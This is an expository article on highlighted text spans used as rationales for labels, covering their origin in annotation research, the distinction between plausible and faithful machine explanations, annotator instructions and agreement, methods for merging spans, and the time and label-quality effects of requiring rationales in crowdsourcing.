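# Highlighted text spans as reasons for labels: their use in annotation and their reliability as explanations of classifiers

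## What a highlighted rationale is and what it is used for

In text annotation, a rationale is a part of a text that someone has marked as the reason for its label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of datasets that contain human explanations, includes a short film review whose writer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and is "not going to waste any more words on it". An annotator chooses the label "negative" from a list of two and highlights "extraordinarily horrendous". This highlighted span, or stretch of the original text, is the rationale.

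Most labelled collections of this kind are made to train text classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new texts. A classifier's labels can also come with highlighted words, selected either by the classifier itself or by a separate method that analyses it. These machine rationales look the same on the page as human rationales.

Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for human rationales: they give a classifier more to learn from than the label alone, teach models to produce their own explanations, and provide a standard for judging machine rationales. Highlighting has spread well beyond film reviews. *ProBel* (2026), a dataset for detecting propaganda in two languages, combines labels, spans that show one of 23 propaganda techniques, and written reasons. The paper mentions fact-checking, hate speech and deception as other tasks that use marked spans.

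### Why a label alone says little

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced the idea to language processing in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Their argument starts from the credit assignment problem, in which a learning algorithm has to work out which of a text's many features are responsible for its label.

They used 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and recorded which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occurred in each. The learner needed a weight for every one of those items, but each label was a single yes-or-no answer for a whole review. Most reviews mixed praise, criticism and factual description, and a mostly critical one could still end in a recommendation.

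A classifier can learn to rely on words that correlate with a label but don't express it. This is easiest to see in a simple classifier, such as the one Wang and Culotta (2020) trained in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, which gives each word a positive or negative weight and decides by their sum. Trained on sentences from film reviews, it gave large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also to "spielberg". It gave large negative weights to "boring", "failure" and "seagal", the surname of a martial-arts actor, and the weight for "seagal" was more negative than the one for "failure". Modern neural classifiers show something similar. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) found that RoBERTa, a neural language model, grouped "Spielberg" with genuinely positive words after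 further training for the classification task.

A human reader knows at once that a director's name is not praise. Wang and Culotta approximated that knowledge by comparing sentences in which different words fill nearly the same place. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" contributes to the label. When "kevin" replaces "spielberg" after "under the direction of", the label stays positive, which suggests that the name does not contribute. More labelled reviews from the same source may not stop a classifier from giving weight to "spielberg", because the director's films did get good reviews and the correlation holds in the test data as well. For the same reason, as Wang and Culotta point out, the misplaced weight often doesn't reduce measured accuracy. It can cause errors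 when Spielberg makes a bad film.

As a remedy, Zaidan and colleagues proposed that annotators, who already give the right answer, "should also indicate why, at least by coarse hints", by highlighting a few phrases as they read. Annotators only have to judge whether a phrase supports the label they are giving. They don't need to know how the program represents text or whether a word is a good sign in general. Zaidan and colleagues expected this to take little extra effort, since annotators have to find some grounds for the label anyway. They passed the hints to the learner through copies of the reviews with marked spans removed. Their aim was better classification from fewer labelled texts. Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) note in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* that explaining the classifier was not the main objective at that point.

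### Spans and written reasons

Annotators can also give their reasons in their own words, which researchers call a free-text explanation. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate this with a pair of sentences from a dataset in which annotators decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In one sentence a white race dog runs on the track, and in the other it runs around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the written explanation is that a race track "is not usually in someone's yard". An annotator could highlight "track" and "yard", but the fact that connects them isn't in the text.

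Tan (2021) argues in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that a highlight is evidence rather than an explanation, because it leaves out how the evidence leads to the label. In Tan's example, two sentences support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. One names the album and the other gives a date for "it". Even if both are highlighted, the reader still has to work out what "it" refers to. Some labels also have no text to highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović observe that a comment is labeled "no personal attack" because it doesn't contain one.

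These gaps matter little for film reviews, since most people can see why "horrendous" suggests a negative review. Unlike a written reason, such as the sentence about race tracks and yards, a highlighted span is part of the classifier's input. This is a large advantage, because a researcher can remove the span, run the classifier again and see what changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trace the term "rationale" to human annotations from 2007. They object to using it for words that a program selects, because it suggests an intention behind the selection, and they prefer "highlight". "Rationale" is still the more common term.

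### Where machine rationales come from

Most machine rationales come from attribution methods, procedures that score each word of the input for its influence on the classifier's output. The top-scoring words then become the highlight. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts these methods into families:

- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and record how far the output shifts.
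- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word.
- Surrogate methods such as LIME run the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fit a simple, readable model to the results.
- Shapley methods, which borrow from game theory, estimate what a word contributes when it joins different combinations of the other words.

A list of single-word scores can miss effects that depend on combinations of words. In Sun's example, a name matters because it occurs both in a claim and in the evidence for it.

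Attention is a component of the classifier itself. A neural network layer with attention builds its representation of a text by mixing information from different words, and the attention weights determine how much each word contributes. A large weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the word itself is important, because the weights usually apply to representations that have already absorbed information from neighbouring words. In the review above, a large weight on "film" might reflect information from "horrendous". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, suggests that this mixing is probably why attention weights do not generally show what a prediction is based on.

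Jacovi and Goldberg describe several practical uses for machine highlights. Someone who disputes a decision can point to a passage the classifier wrongly ignored. A developer can find out whether an error came from using the wrong words or from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right ones. A user who does not know the correct answer can decide how far to trust the classifier's answer. In each case, the person assumes the highlight shows what the classifier used.

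### Three claims about the same span

Highlighting "extraordinarily horrendous" can support three different claims: that the words justify the label, that they led the annotator to choose it, and that they led the classifier to predict it. People easily confuse these claims.

Whether the words justify the label depends on the text, not on who marked them or whether anyone did, so any competent reader can check it.

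The founding paper is ambiguous about whether a rationale records what influenced the annotator or justifies the label. Zaidan and colleagues introduce rationales as phrases that "significantly influenced" the annotator's judgement, but their instructions asked for words that "would tell someone to see the movie", which is a request for justification. In the 1,800 reviews used for their learning experiments, the labels were already fixed when the annotator marked support for them, so the spans may be excellent reasons for the labels but do not record how anyone arrived at them.

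People may also be unable to supply such a record if asked. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people often misreport what influenced their judgements. In one experiment, participants wrote an essay against their own opinion and shifted towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave the new opinion. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people mostly explain a judgement by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause it, and that they are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the inaccurate reasons people give for everyday choices, adds that someone who hears "why?" as a request for justification may never look for the cause.

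More recent work suggests that people know their own choices somewhat better than the earlier studies implied. In "choice blindness" experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a participant picked, and many participants then give reasons for choosing the one they rejected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 64 people. Participants' pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported anything, and participants often admitted later that they had noticed but kept quiet. Still, remembering which picture one chose is much easier than knowing which of its features led to the choice.

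The doubt is probably mild for film reviews, since a word like "horrendous" is a noticeable and plausible cause of an annotator's judgement. It is more serious where the judgement may depend on something the annotator would not notice or would not admit. Tan gives the example of admission decisions, where people can cite legitimate information to justify a preference that is actually based on race.

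Eye movements offer a partial outside check on highlighted rationales. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) filmed people searching a paragraph for the answer to a question, then tested how well the time spent looking at each word picked out the span marked as the answer. Average scores ranged from about 0.59 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because webcams are imprecise and other people had marked the answers, the scores are weak evidence about any one reader's reasons, but they suggest that where people look is only loosely related to what people mark.

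Whether the highlighted span affected the classifier's output depends on the classifier's computation, so rereading the review or asking the annotator cannot settle it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar point about language models that comment on people's choices. A convincing reason is evidence that the model can produce convincing reasons, but showing what caused the choice requires different evidence.

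### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out two terms for judging machine rationales. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a highlight means how well it matches what they would mark or accept as the reason. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, so a faithful highlight shows the text the classifier relied on. Researchers still use this distinction, for instance in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

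Suppose a reviewer calls a thriller gripping and beautifully shot, and mentions its star, whose earlier films drew mostly good reviews. An annotator highlights the praise. A classifier correctly labels the review positive, but almost entirely because of the actor's name. Highlighting "gripping" and "beautifully shot" as the classifier's reasons would be plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting the name would be faithful, though most readers would think it a silly reason. The correct label doesn't help in choosing between the two highlights. If the actor later makes a bad film, the classifier may label its negative reviews positive. A developer who had seen the name highlighted could have predicted this error, whereas the highlighted praise would have wrongly suggested that the classifier relied on the reviewer's opinion of the film.

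The most common way to score machine rationales is to measure how far they overlap with human ones. In the thriller example, this would give the misleading highlight a higher score than the informative one. DeYoung and colleagues treat such overlap as a measure of plausibility and say that it cannot establish what the model relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

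Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with correct labels, because a faithful method has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. However, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, asks annotators to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5 by considering whether the prediction would probably change without the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that these ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

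Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations than without them also doesn't establish that the explanations reflect how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

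The remaining option is to change the text itself, for example by deleting the highlighted words and checking how the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect even this to settle whether an explanation is faithful, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will be wrong in some case that a determined critic can find. They therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. In the thriller example, the classifier might have given some weight to "gripping" and rather more to the actor.

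## What annotators are asked to mark and how far they agree

Researchers who score machine rationales by their overlap with human ones need the human ones to be reasonably stable. That stability depends a good deal on the annotators' instructions, which many papers don't report in full. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked for the instructions behind the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark, but found no detailed ones for the three sets of spans that DeYoung and colleagues had collected themselves.

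### Enough evidence or all of it

In their 2007 guidelines for film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to mark "enough rationales to provide convincing support" for the label, but said they need not "go out of [their] way to mark everything". They let annotators skim plot summaries and said that anyone rereading a paragraph to look for more spans was probably working too hard. The sample spans included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie".

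Enough-evidence marking saves effort and still gives a good reason for the label, but scoring machine rationales against the marked spans can penalize valid ones. Suppose a review calls a film "great" twice and the annotator marks only the first. A classifier may properly rely on the second, but a rationale that highlights it will count as a miss. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that a valid rationale doesn't have to include all the evidence, but that researchers need all-evidence marking to compare human spans with machine rationales that are supposed to be complete.

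DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected new all-evidence spans for some of the film reviews and for part of two datasets with long documents. They treated the other four datasets as already more or less all-evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree with them about one of the four, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which contains about 570,000 sentence pairs, including the one about the race dog on the track. Camburu and colleagues encouraged annotators to state everything that made two sentences contradict each other, but accepted an explanation that gave one element. Since careful readers can reach opposite conclusions from a short description of a dataset, Wiegreffe and Marasović want researchers to publish their instructions to annotators word for word.

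### How the wording changes the spans

Chiang and Lee tested the effect of how the instructions are worded. They took 100 sentences from SST-2, a collection of short film-review excerpts, and 100 multiple-choice questions from CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions. Crowd workers saw the correct answer and marked the important words. Some had to mark words that "support" the answer, and others had to mark words that are "critical for predicting" it. Some also saw sample annotations, with either a few key words or long continuous phrases marked. Another group had to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

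Workers given the removal wording marked the fewest words, about 21% of those in the film sentences, compared with 45% for workers who had seen the long sample phrases. The removal wording also led to the best agreement between workers on these sentences, while sample annotations did not improve agreement. Most of these patterns did not hold on the common-sense questions, so precise instructions may not always help.

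The instructions given to annotators can change which attribution method seems to match their spans best. Chiang and Lee compared two gradient methods using the same classifier and film sentences throughout, with a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Against spans from the removal wording, Integrated Gradients scored 0.47 and the plain gradient method 0.42. Against spans from workers who had seen long sample phrases, Integrated Gradients scored 0.34 and the plain method 0.41.

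Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, adopted the removal wording for CoS-E. Their annotators marked a word if "removing it will decrease your confidence toward your chosen label". For SST-2 and for DynaSent, a collection of product and service reviews, they asked instead for all the words that show "evidence" for the label. They thought "evidence" would confuse people on CoS-E's common-sense questions. For example, the answer to a question about where you find the most leaves is "forest", but nothing in the question is evidence that a forest has more leaves than a field.

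The removal wording resembles a researcher's test of deleting words and rerunning a classifier, except that the annotator has to imagine the result. Taken literally, it can also lead annotators to leave out repeated words. If a review contains "great" twice, removing either one may leave a reader just as confident, in which case the annotator would mark neither.

Careless work is a separate problem. Chiang and Lee warned workers that they would reject any submission with no marked words, but about 17% of the CoS-E submissions from workers with an approval rating above 80% on the crowdsourcing platform were still empty. Among workers rated above 95%, about 1.7% of submissions were empty, but some of these workers marked only the first word of a text or seemingly random words. For the wording experiments, Chiang and Lee picked reliable workers by hand.

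### Words, phrases or sentences

Most of the datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović survey let annotators mark a stretch of text of any length. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset of tweets with moral labels, asks annotators to mark a word or phrase and encourages them not to use the same span for several labels. In FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a text, annotators mark whole sentences, which suits the task because a single word rarely supports or refutes a claim. A dataset of court cases about alleged legal violations uses paragraphs.

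Sometimes the unit was chosen for another purpose. MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, has marked sentences because its makers wanted to check that each question required information from several sentences. Researchers later reused the marked sentences as rationales.

### Whose label the span supports

Annotators can mark the reasons for a label they chose themselves or for one that someone else chose. Camburu and colleagues supplied the labels. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators choose their own, partly because people are often wrong about the reasons for other people's choices. They also worried that a supplied label might suit the intuitions of some groups better than others. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend getting the label and the span from the same person where possible. Otherwise, they suggest asking annotators whether they agree with the label, since someone who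 doubts it can only guess at a justification.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a hate-speech dataset of 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that label. On average they marked about 5.5 of the 23 or so words and symbols in a post. Mathew and colleagues tried to send each post back to the people who had labelled it but could not always do so, so some spans may justify a label that the person marking them had not chosen.

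### Labels that depend on something missing

Some labels, such as "no personal attack", give annotators nothing to highlight, and researchers have handled them in several ways. Mathew and colleagues did not ask for spans in normal posts, and gave every word in those posts the same weight when they turned spans into training targets. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues excluded neutral reviews because they considered rationales for such reviews ill-defined, although annotators could still label a review neutral.

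Camburu and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each label. Their annotators saw two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label for the relation between them:

| Label | Meaning | What annotators had to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The hypothesis follows from the premise | At least one word in the premise |
| Contradiction | The hypothesis conflicts with the premise | At least one word in each sentence |
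| Neutral | Neither of these holds | Words in the hypothesis only |

In one contradictory pair, an adult "holds a stick" in the premise and walks away "empty-handed" in the hypothesis, so an annotator can mark the conflicting words in both sentences. In a neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child on a swing, and the hypothesis calls them a mother and her daughter. The annotator can mark "mother" and "daughter", which go beyond what the premise states.

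The neutral rule makes sense as a hint for the annotator, who then wrote an explanation using the marked words, but the span doesn't work as a rationale on its own. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a hypothesis in which a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. If only the marked words remain, the premise is blank, and a reader couldn't tell that the pair is neutral. They advise researchers to check whether highlighting can explain a label before asking for spans.

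### How far annotators agree

Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators, two of whom were co-authors and two paid students. The annotators' labels were correct for 92% to 97% of the reviews, but the average number of spans they marked ranged from 5.0 to 11.4 per review. Zaidan and colleagues counted a span as shared if it overlapped any span by the other annotator, a lenient standard because one word in common is enough. The most thorough annotator shared 80% of the least thorough annotator's spans, but the least thorough shared only 40% of the most thorough annotator's. Depending on the annotator, 76% to 91% of spans overlapped a span by at least one of the other three.

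Annotators who mark the same text don't always agree on what it shows. In four cases, one annotator marked a passage as support for a positive label and another marked part of it as support for a negative one. One passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". In another, the film *Beloved* "acts like an incredibly difficult chamber drama paired with a ghost story", where "difficult" could be either praise or complaint.

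Later researchers mostly compare annotators word by word. The simplest measure, the share of words on which two people made the same decision, is misleading because most words stay unmarked. If two people each mark a random 10% of a text, they will agree on 82% of the words. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

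If the same two people agreed on 95% of the words, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. DeYoung and colleagues report kappa for six of the seven ERASER datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Kappa | Texts | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking claims | 0.85 | 24 | Team members with existing spans |
| e-SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 0.74 | 9,807 | Each of three annotators with the majority |
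| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.73 | 99 | Team members with existing spans |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 0.71 | 96 | Each of two annotators with the majority |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 0.62 | 100 | Team members with existing spans |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.62 | 199 | Each of three annotators with the majority |

In the seventh dataset, Evidence Inference, the task is to determine what a clinical trial found. Doctors marked the spans meant to cover all the evidence, but only one doctor marked each text, so their agreement could not be measured. DeYoung and colleagues expected it to be high because the doctors were experts.

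DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better, which fits the usual reading of kappa. But the figures probably overstate agreement, because in three of the datasets each annotator's marks helped form the majority they were compared with. The film reviews had only two annotators, so "majority" presumably meant the words both had marked. On average, only 69% of the words an annotator marked were in that set. The FEVER figure is the highest in the table but comes from just 24 texts.

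Agreement is lower for hate speech. Researchers often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and works with any number of annotators. For HateXplain, *Disagreeing Rationales* gives an alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for spans, while Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.46 for labels. Agreement is higher for HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, at 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for spans. This is not surprising, since it had two expert annotators and only two labels, offensive and not offensive.

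In HateXplain, people who disagree about the label often mark the same words, much as in the film reviews of 2007. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied posts that some annotators labelled hateful and others offensive. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words that both had marked by the number that at least one had marked. The average was 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs marked identical words but chose different labels.

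Muhumuza and colleagues argue that these annotators saw the same evidence but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places, rather than misreading the posts. This is plausible, and would mean that the span alone cannot explain the choice of label. However, Mathew and colleagues asked for spans that could justify the final label, so two annotators who chose different labels may have marked the same words partly because both were justifying the majority's choice.

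### Merging several people's spans

If three people mark different words in a text, a researcher who wants a single rationale has to combine their marks. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives an example from HateXplain, a post that attacks supporters of illegal immigration and calls them "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hateful and one labelled it offensive. Majority merging keeps a word if at least two of the three annotators marked it, and union merging keeps it if anyone did. Graded merging scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it.

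| Words in the post | Marked by | Majority | Union | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 of 3 | kept | kept | 1 |
| illegal, liberal | 2 of 3 | kept | kept | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 of 3 | dropped | kept | 0.33 |
| all other words | 0 of 3 | dropped | dropped | 0 |

Majority merging drops "idiot", the plainest insult in the post. Only the annotator who labelled the post offensive rather than hateful marked the word, so the vote removes what may have been the best evidence for the minority label. Union merging keeps the word but gives it the same weight as words that everyone marked. For the original dataset, Mathew and colleagues averaged the spans and converted the averages into weights that add up to 1.

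*Disagreeing Rationales* tests how much this choice matters for classifiers trained on the spans. One of its two training methods penalises a classifier when its attention weights differ from the human rationale. The paper scores the classifiers' rationales by token F1, which combines the share of words selected by the classifier that people also marked with the share of words marked by people that the classifier also selected. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical.

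With this method, the merging rule hardly affected how often the classifier chose the right label. Accuracy stayed between 0.66 and 0.70 on HateXplain and close to 0.90 on HateBRXplain. The match with human spans varied far more:

| Spans used in training | Token F1, HateXplain | Token F1, HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Union | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Graded, first penalty formula | 0.47 | 0.32 |
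| Graded, second penalty formula | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The paper concludes that graded and other less strict merging generally gives better results, but its figures are more mixed. On HateBRXplain, majority spans gave the best match, even on a measure designed for graded scores. The two graded rows differ from each other more than the better one differs from majority merging, so the penalty formula seems to matter at least as much as the merging rule. The graded runs also used graded labels, such as two-thirds hateful and one-third offensive, so it is hard to attribute any change to the spans alone. Each configuration used one fixed random seed, so small differences may be noise.

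### Whose rationales classifiers match

If people differ in what they mark, a classifier's rationales may match some people's better than others'. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recruited annotators in six groups, one for each combination of three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White) and two age ranges (under 36 and over 37). One person from each group labelled and marked each text. After exclusions, 744 annotators remained, each handling about ten texts. To keep disagreement about labels out of the comparison, the researchers used only texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, leaving 152 to 209 texts per dataset.

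White annotators' spans were on average the most similar to everyone else's. Young Black annotators' spans were the least similar, especially in the two review datasets.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 neural language models on each task and extracted machine rationales with two attribution methods, one based on attention and one on gradients. In the review datasets, the machine rationales generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, and tended to match White annotators best. The exception was SST-2, where they matched young White annotators better than older ones. On the common-sense questions, the match hardly differed between groups.

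The gaps between groups are modest. With the gradient-based method, token F1 averaged 0.29 across all 16 models, and the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by about 0.05. Larger models usually predicted the labels better, but in most tests their rationales matched people's less well, and the gaps between groups did not shrink with model size. A better match with a group's labels was not associated with a better match with its spans.

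Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that models will probably be less robust for the groups whose reasons they match less well. The evidence is indirect, because overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Each text also had only one annotator per group, so group differences are hard to separate from individual habits. The group boundaries were uncertain too, since many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino described themselves as White in the survey, and the researchers replaced them.

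## What requiring a span does to labels and annotation time

Marking spans takes time that annotators could spend labelling more texts. Zaidan and colleagues measured this time in 2007 with the four annotators whose spans they compared. They split 150 film reviews into three sets of 50, each half positive and half negative. For one set, annotators only chose labels. For another, they saw the correct labels and marked spans that supported them. For the third, they chose labels and marked spans.

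Zaidan and colleagues reported most of their annotation times per kilobyte of text. The table converts them to minutes for a review of 4.1 kilobytes, the average length in the label-only set.

| Annotator | Label only | Spans only | Label and spans | Label and spans, relative to label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 times |
| Student B | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.5 times |
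| Co-author A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 times |
| Co-author B | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 times |

For three of the four annotators, adding spans roughly doubled the time. Student B was the fastest at choosing labels but marked about ten spans per review, twice as many as Student A. The students' times are probably more reliable, since the students used the same software and did the three tasks in mixed order, so that practice would not favour one task. But their results are the furthest apart, so "roughly double" is a loose estimate.

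Choosing a label and marking spans together took less time than doing them separately. The time saved was 38% for Student A, 27% for Co-author A and 22% for Student B, but only 4% for Co-author B. Zaidan and colleagues had expected this, since choosing a label already involves finding reasons for it.

They considered film reviews close to the worst case, because annotators mark many phrases to support a single yes-or-no answer. They expected spans to add proportionally less time in tasks such as marking names in a text, where each label takes more work and needs fewer spans. Whether the extra minutes would be better spent on more labels depends on how much a classifier learns from the spans.

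### Judging web pages with and without an excerpt

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested whether marking spans changes the quality of the labels, which Zaidan and colleagues had not done. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reported the same experiments more fully.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read what someone was searching for and rated a web page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". Researchers use such ratings to evaluate search engines. The 700 pages already had ratings from TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, and those ratings served as the correct answers.

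There were three versions of the task:

- In the standard version, workers only rated the page.
- In the rationale version, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. If no text on the page did, they typed a fixed sentence instead, which happened about 10% of the time.
- In the two-stage version, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt. Four reviewers then saw both, presented as the work of someone called Tom, and confirmed or changed the rating.

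Each version collected five judgments per page, or 10,500 in total. Anyone on the platform could take part, and there were no test questions to screen out bad work. The results below reduce the ratings to "relevant" or "not relevant":

| | Standard | Rationale | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% | n/a |
| Accuracy of one worker plus one reviewer | n/a | n/a | 85% |
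| Accuracy of five workers, by majority vote | 84% | 92% | 96% |

A single worker who had to supply an excerpt was almost as accurate as a majority vote of five workers who did not. The gain was similar on a finer scale with two levels of relevance, where a single worker's accuracy rose from 47% to 64%.

The two-stage figures need more caution. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that reviewing encourages critical thinking, but the reviewers had all seen the same rating and excerpt, which would make them agree more even without thinking harder. Someone else's reasons can also be persuasive. *Arguments that Alter Minds*, a 2025 paper on common-sense questions, found that arguments written by language models change how plausible people find an answer.

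Kutlu and colleagues also say that the reviewer corrected 82% of the first worker's errors and introduced no new ones. Their figures imply a final accuracy of 96%, the same as all five workers achieved together, so the claim probably describes the reviewers' combined decision. A single reviewer helped much less.

Supplying an excerpt added little time for experienced workers, defined as those who completed at least 20 tasks. They averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without, while a review took 26 seconds. These workers were 8% of the total but did about half the work. Times for the rationale version fell more slowly over a worker's first tasks, so supplying an excerpt probably did slow newcomers down. Since both versions paid five cents, the extra time would have lowered their hourly earnings.

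Requiring a span added less time than in 2007, probably because pasting one passage is less work than marking five to eleven phrases, and because people who found the job slow could leave.

### Why crowd workers and experts disagree

For the larger study *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected 24,955 judgments with excerpts for 4,991 pages from a later TREC collection. The majority rating from five workers matched the expert rating for 80% of pages, compared with 92% in the earlier experiment. The two studies differed in several ways, including how the researchers chose the pages and whether workers saw live pages or saved copies. Because every worker had to supply an excerpt, the 2018 study cannot show what effect the requirement had.

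Other parts of the task can also affect accuracy. In a side experiment with 370 pages, workers were 67% accurate when they jumped between search topics and 78% accurate when they finished one topic before starting another. This 11-point difference is larger than the eight points that requiring excerpts added to the majority vote in 2016.

Two of the researchers then examined 200 pages on which the crowd majority and the expert disagreed. They judged each page themselves before looking at the other ratings, and ended up disagreeing with the expert on 48.5% of them. They attributed 21.5% to clear expert error and 20% to different ideas of what counts as relevant. One topic was folk remedies for a sore throat, and the expert had apparently decided that home and herbal remedies did not count. The researchers agreed with the crowd on eight of the nine pages they checked for that topic. Measured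 accuracy therefore probably understates how good the crowd's labels were.

The researchers also attributed 37% of the 1,000 individual crowd judgments on these pages to worker error, mostly misunderstanding the topic or missing relevant content. The workers' excerpts helped distinguish the kinds of error. For a topic asking for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association, one worker rated a page "definitely relevant" and pasted in a description of the disease, which suggests the worker misunderstood the request. Another worker quoted Sun Tzu for a topic asking for Sun Tzu quotes, but rated the page "definitely not relevant", perhaps by clicking the wrong button.

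Judging by the excerpts, about 27% of the crowd ratings that the researchers agreed with seemed to be right by accident, for instance because the excerpt came from a different page.

An excerpt is less informative when the rating is "not relevant", because an irrelevant passage doesn't show that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Some workers in the earlier experiments entered "N/A" instead. McDonnell and colleagues had considered requiring excerpts only for relevant pages, but this would have made "not relevant" the quicker answer and might have tempted workers to choose it. Zaidan and colleagues suggested saving time by asking for spans only for the rarer labels, which carries the same risk.

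### Why the labels improve

Requiring a span might improve labels by making annotators read more carefully, driving careless ones away, or making bad work easier to catch.

McDonnell and colleagues ignored the excerpts when they calculated the rise from 65% to 80%, so catching bad work afterwards cannot explain it. But workers did not know the excerpts would be ignored, so fear of being caught may still have made them more careful.

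Discarding judgments whose excerpts had little text in common with other workers' excerpts gave mixed results. It raised majority accuracy from 92% to 96% in the 2016 experiment but lowered it from 80% to 78% in 2018. Using software to check whether each excerpt came from the page being judged is simpler and looks more dependable. In 2018, this check flagged 2,878 judgments (11.5%) with text from a different page.

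Those judgments also show that many careless workers don't leave. The same problem appeared in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), where crowd workers had to write a short explanation for each label. Although only workers with good records could take part, the researchers rejected 49% of 2,363 submissions, mainly because the explanations were meaningless or copied. Approved submissions took three minutes on average, and the overall average implies that rejected ones took about one minute and 40 seconds.

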